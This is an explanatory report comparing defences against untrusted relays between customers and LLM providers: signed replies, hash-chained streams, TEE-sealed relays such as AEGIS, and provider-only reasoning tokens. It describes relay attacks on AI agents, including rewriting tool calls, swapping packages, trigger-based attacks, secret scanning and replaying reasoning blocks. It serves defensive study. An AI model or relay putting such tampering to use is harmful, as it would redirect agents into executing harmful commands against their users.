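Sign-c signs the parts of a reply that an honest relay shouldn't need to change. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole reply and having relays declare any changes they make. An issuer (the provider or a gateway the customer trusts) attaches a signed statement linking the request to the reply. The customer can choose which parts of the request the statement covers, so a relay can, for example, add a tracking number without causing verification to fail.

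AEX also handles streaming, in which a reply arrives in small chunks. It links the chunks with a chain of hashes. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation for chunk number i, with contents C_i, is:

h_i = SHA-256(i, C_i)

c_i = SHA-256(c_(i−1), h_i)

The starting value c_0 comes from the hash of the request. For a reply in three chunks, the issuer signs c_3. If a relay drops the second chunk, the customer's software counts the third chunk as number 2 and computes a final value that doesn't match the signed one. Changing, adding or swapping chunks also causes a mismatch, as does attaching the whole stream to another request.

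A signature at the end of a stream comes too late for an agent that acts on the first tool call while the rest is still arriving. AEX therefore lets the issuer sign values during the stream, so the customer can verify the beginning before the end arrives. This works only if nobody has modified the stream.

When a relay has a good reason to modify a reply, such as removing personal details, it signs a receipt containing the hashes of the reply before and after the change. The customer checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain from the provider's original to the reply it received. The customer never sees the original, so it can't tell whether the change was reasonable. If the customer trusts the relay's signature, the relay could replace a safe command with a harmful one, sign a receipt for the change, and pass the check. Guan acknowledges this limit. The receipt would still record who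 made the change.

A customer can mark the signed statement as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. A dishonest relay could ignore this setting, so the customer's software still needs its own rule to reject unsigned replies, as in sign-c.

Guan built a prototype and ran it on one computer with a simulated provider. All 100 timed runs passed verification, which typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The tests also included altered and cut-off replies. The tests show that software can follow the protocol, but not how often it would reject honest traffic from real relays.

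*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, and not an adopted standard. The draft is dated 31 March 2026, has a stated expiry date of 2 October 2026, and contains no implementation or measurements.

For each answer, the provider would sign a hash of the raw output bytes, together with the model's name, a hash of its weights, the time and, optionally, a hash of the prompt. Harmless reformatting by a relay would break this signature, a problem that sign-c avoids. The signature for a streamed answer comes at the end, although providers may also sign individual chunks. The draft's steps for checking an answer start with the key identifier in the response and don't cover cases where a relay has removed that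 identifier.

The customer would fetch the provider's keys from the provider's web domain, which the customer's software must know in advance. The weight hash is only the provider's claim, although the draft includes a place for hardware attestation, which could support it.

The draft puts a sequence number in each signed answer, which could also expose business information. If the provider counts all its customers' requests in one sequence, a customer could estimate how busy the service is by comparing the numbers in two answers it received. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking a provider's computation, uses random values instead for this reason.

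### Sealing the relay in a TEE

Signatures don't stop a relay from reading prompts, and they require the provider to sign responses. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a relay that avoids both problems by handling readable traffic only inside a TEE. A small program on the customer's computer checks the TEE's attestation before sending any prompt.

The code inside the TEE passes prompts and answers along unchanged and can send them only to destinations fixed in the attested software. The operator's ordinary server still checks accounts, chooses which provider account to use and counts tokens for billing, but it handles only encrypted messages. The provider receives a normal request and doesn't have to change anything.

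AEGIS is built on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for rented servers. In tests without it, an ordinary relay could rewrite tool calls, swap software packages, attack only when a trigger appeared, and search traffic for secrets. AEGIS blocked all four attacks. It also completed 100 requests each to OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter. Because OpenRouter is itself a relay, the protection for those requests extended only as far as OpenRouter.

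AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same relay code outside a TEE. AEGIS's delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request, a size that a request with images might reach. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds.

The customer has to know that the attested code is trustworthy. The trusted part is only 851 lines long, and a customer can read it, build it and check that the result has the attested measurement. A public log of releases prevents the operator from quietly giving one customer a different version. In a small test of whether AI tools could help with this review, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is promising, but finding known types of fault in a short program is easier than finding a backdoor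 that someone has tried to hide.

The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. When an answer arrives a few characters at a time, these can reveal the length of each piece, and the AEGIS paper cites work that reconstructed text from such lengths. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to prevent this.

AEGIS also depends on the TEE being secure. The physical attacks described earlier targeted other TEEs, and a relay operator who rents a server from Amazon can't easily install a device in it. The customer must trust Amazon instead, which is sensible if the operator is an unknown reseller.

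*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) uses TEEs more flexibly. It argues that a useful relay can't fix every routing choice in its attested software, because it may need to switch providers when one fails. Instead, the relay signs a record at the end of each request that shows which permitted route it used and ties that route to the complete response. The design also covers evidence about charges, which could help with the unexplained token counts that Wu and colleagues found.

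The four main designs ask different things of the customer and the provider:

| Design | Whom the customer must trust | What the provider must do | Reported cost | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-c (Luo and colleagues) | The provider and the source of the shim | Sign tool calls and publish a key | 2.97 ms per call | A working system on the researchers' own relay |
| AEX (Guan) | Every signer the customer accepts, including relays that declare changes | Sign replies, unless a trusted gateway does so | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to verify | A prototype with a simulated provider |
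| IETF draft (Sharif) | The provider, including its claim about the weights | Sign every answer and publish keys | None reported | A specification |
| AEGIS (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*) | The provider, the TEE and whoever checks the relay's code | Nothing | 5.7 ms for a small request | A working relay, tested with three real services |

For a company that has to use a relay today, AEGIS is the most practical of these designs because the company can use it without waiting for its provider to sign answers. If providers signed their answers, sign-c would be a simpler way to protect coding agents, since it doesn't depend on special hardware. The company could then also use both, AEGIS to keep its prompts secret and sign-c to expose changes made by any relay further along the route.

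### Signatures that only the provider can check

The `signature` field in some API responses belongs to the model's reasoning, the working text that some models produce before they answer. It is easy to mistake for the missing signature on the response as a whole. Many providers don't store the reasoning between requests. They send it to the customer's software in protected form, and the software sends it back when the conversation continues.

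The August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, part of its API documentation, describes the field as a cryptographic token showing that Claude generated the reasoning. Anthropic's API checks the token when the customer sends the reasoning back, which is required only when the model is using tools. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, adds that the field contains the full reasoning, encrypted.

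Neither page describes a way for customers to check the token. McCanna notes in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a blog post based on Anthropic's documentation, that Anthropic holds the key and doesn't send it to the customer's machine. The token is therefore more like an authentication tag than a public digital signature. It protects the provider from customers who might edit the reasoning to steer the model, whereas sign-c protects customers from a relay.

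The readable reasoning customers see may also differ from what the token protects. According to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the API returns a summary of the full reasoning for Claude 4 models. To compare the two, a customer would need the decrypted text, which only the provider can produce.

A relay can't forge a token that Anthropic's API will accept, but this gives the customer little protection. The documentation describes the token as covering the reasoning, not the tool call that follows it. A relay could change the tool call and leave the reasoning untouched. If the customer later returned the reasoning through the same relay, Anthropic's check would still succeed.

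The tokens guard against the kind of padding attack described earlier. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that providers use authenticated encryption for returned reasoning, so they can reject any altered block. The researchers also infer that a valid block can be moved between conversations and even between users. If so, a provider's acceptance of a block shows that it is genuine but not that it belongs to the current conversation.

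*FlashProve-Next* proposes a way for customers to check this link without reading the reasoning. After each turn, the provider gives the customer a public value called an anchor. Leaving out some fixed labels, the anchor for turn i is:

A_i = H(model, session, i, A_(i−1), H(x_i), H(y_i), H(z_i), r_i)

Here x_i is the request, y_i the visible answer and z_i the hidden reasoning. The random value r_i stays hidden too, so nobody can use the anchor to test guesses about the reasoning. Each anchor includes the previous one, so a customer can detect when someone returns the conversation to an earlier state or splits it into two versions. To do this, the customer's software must keep the latest anchor it has verified.
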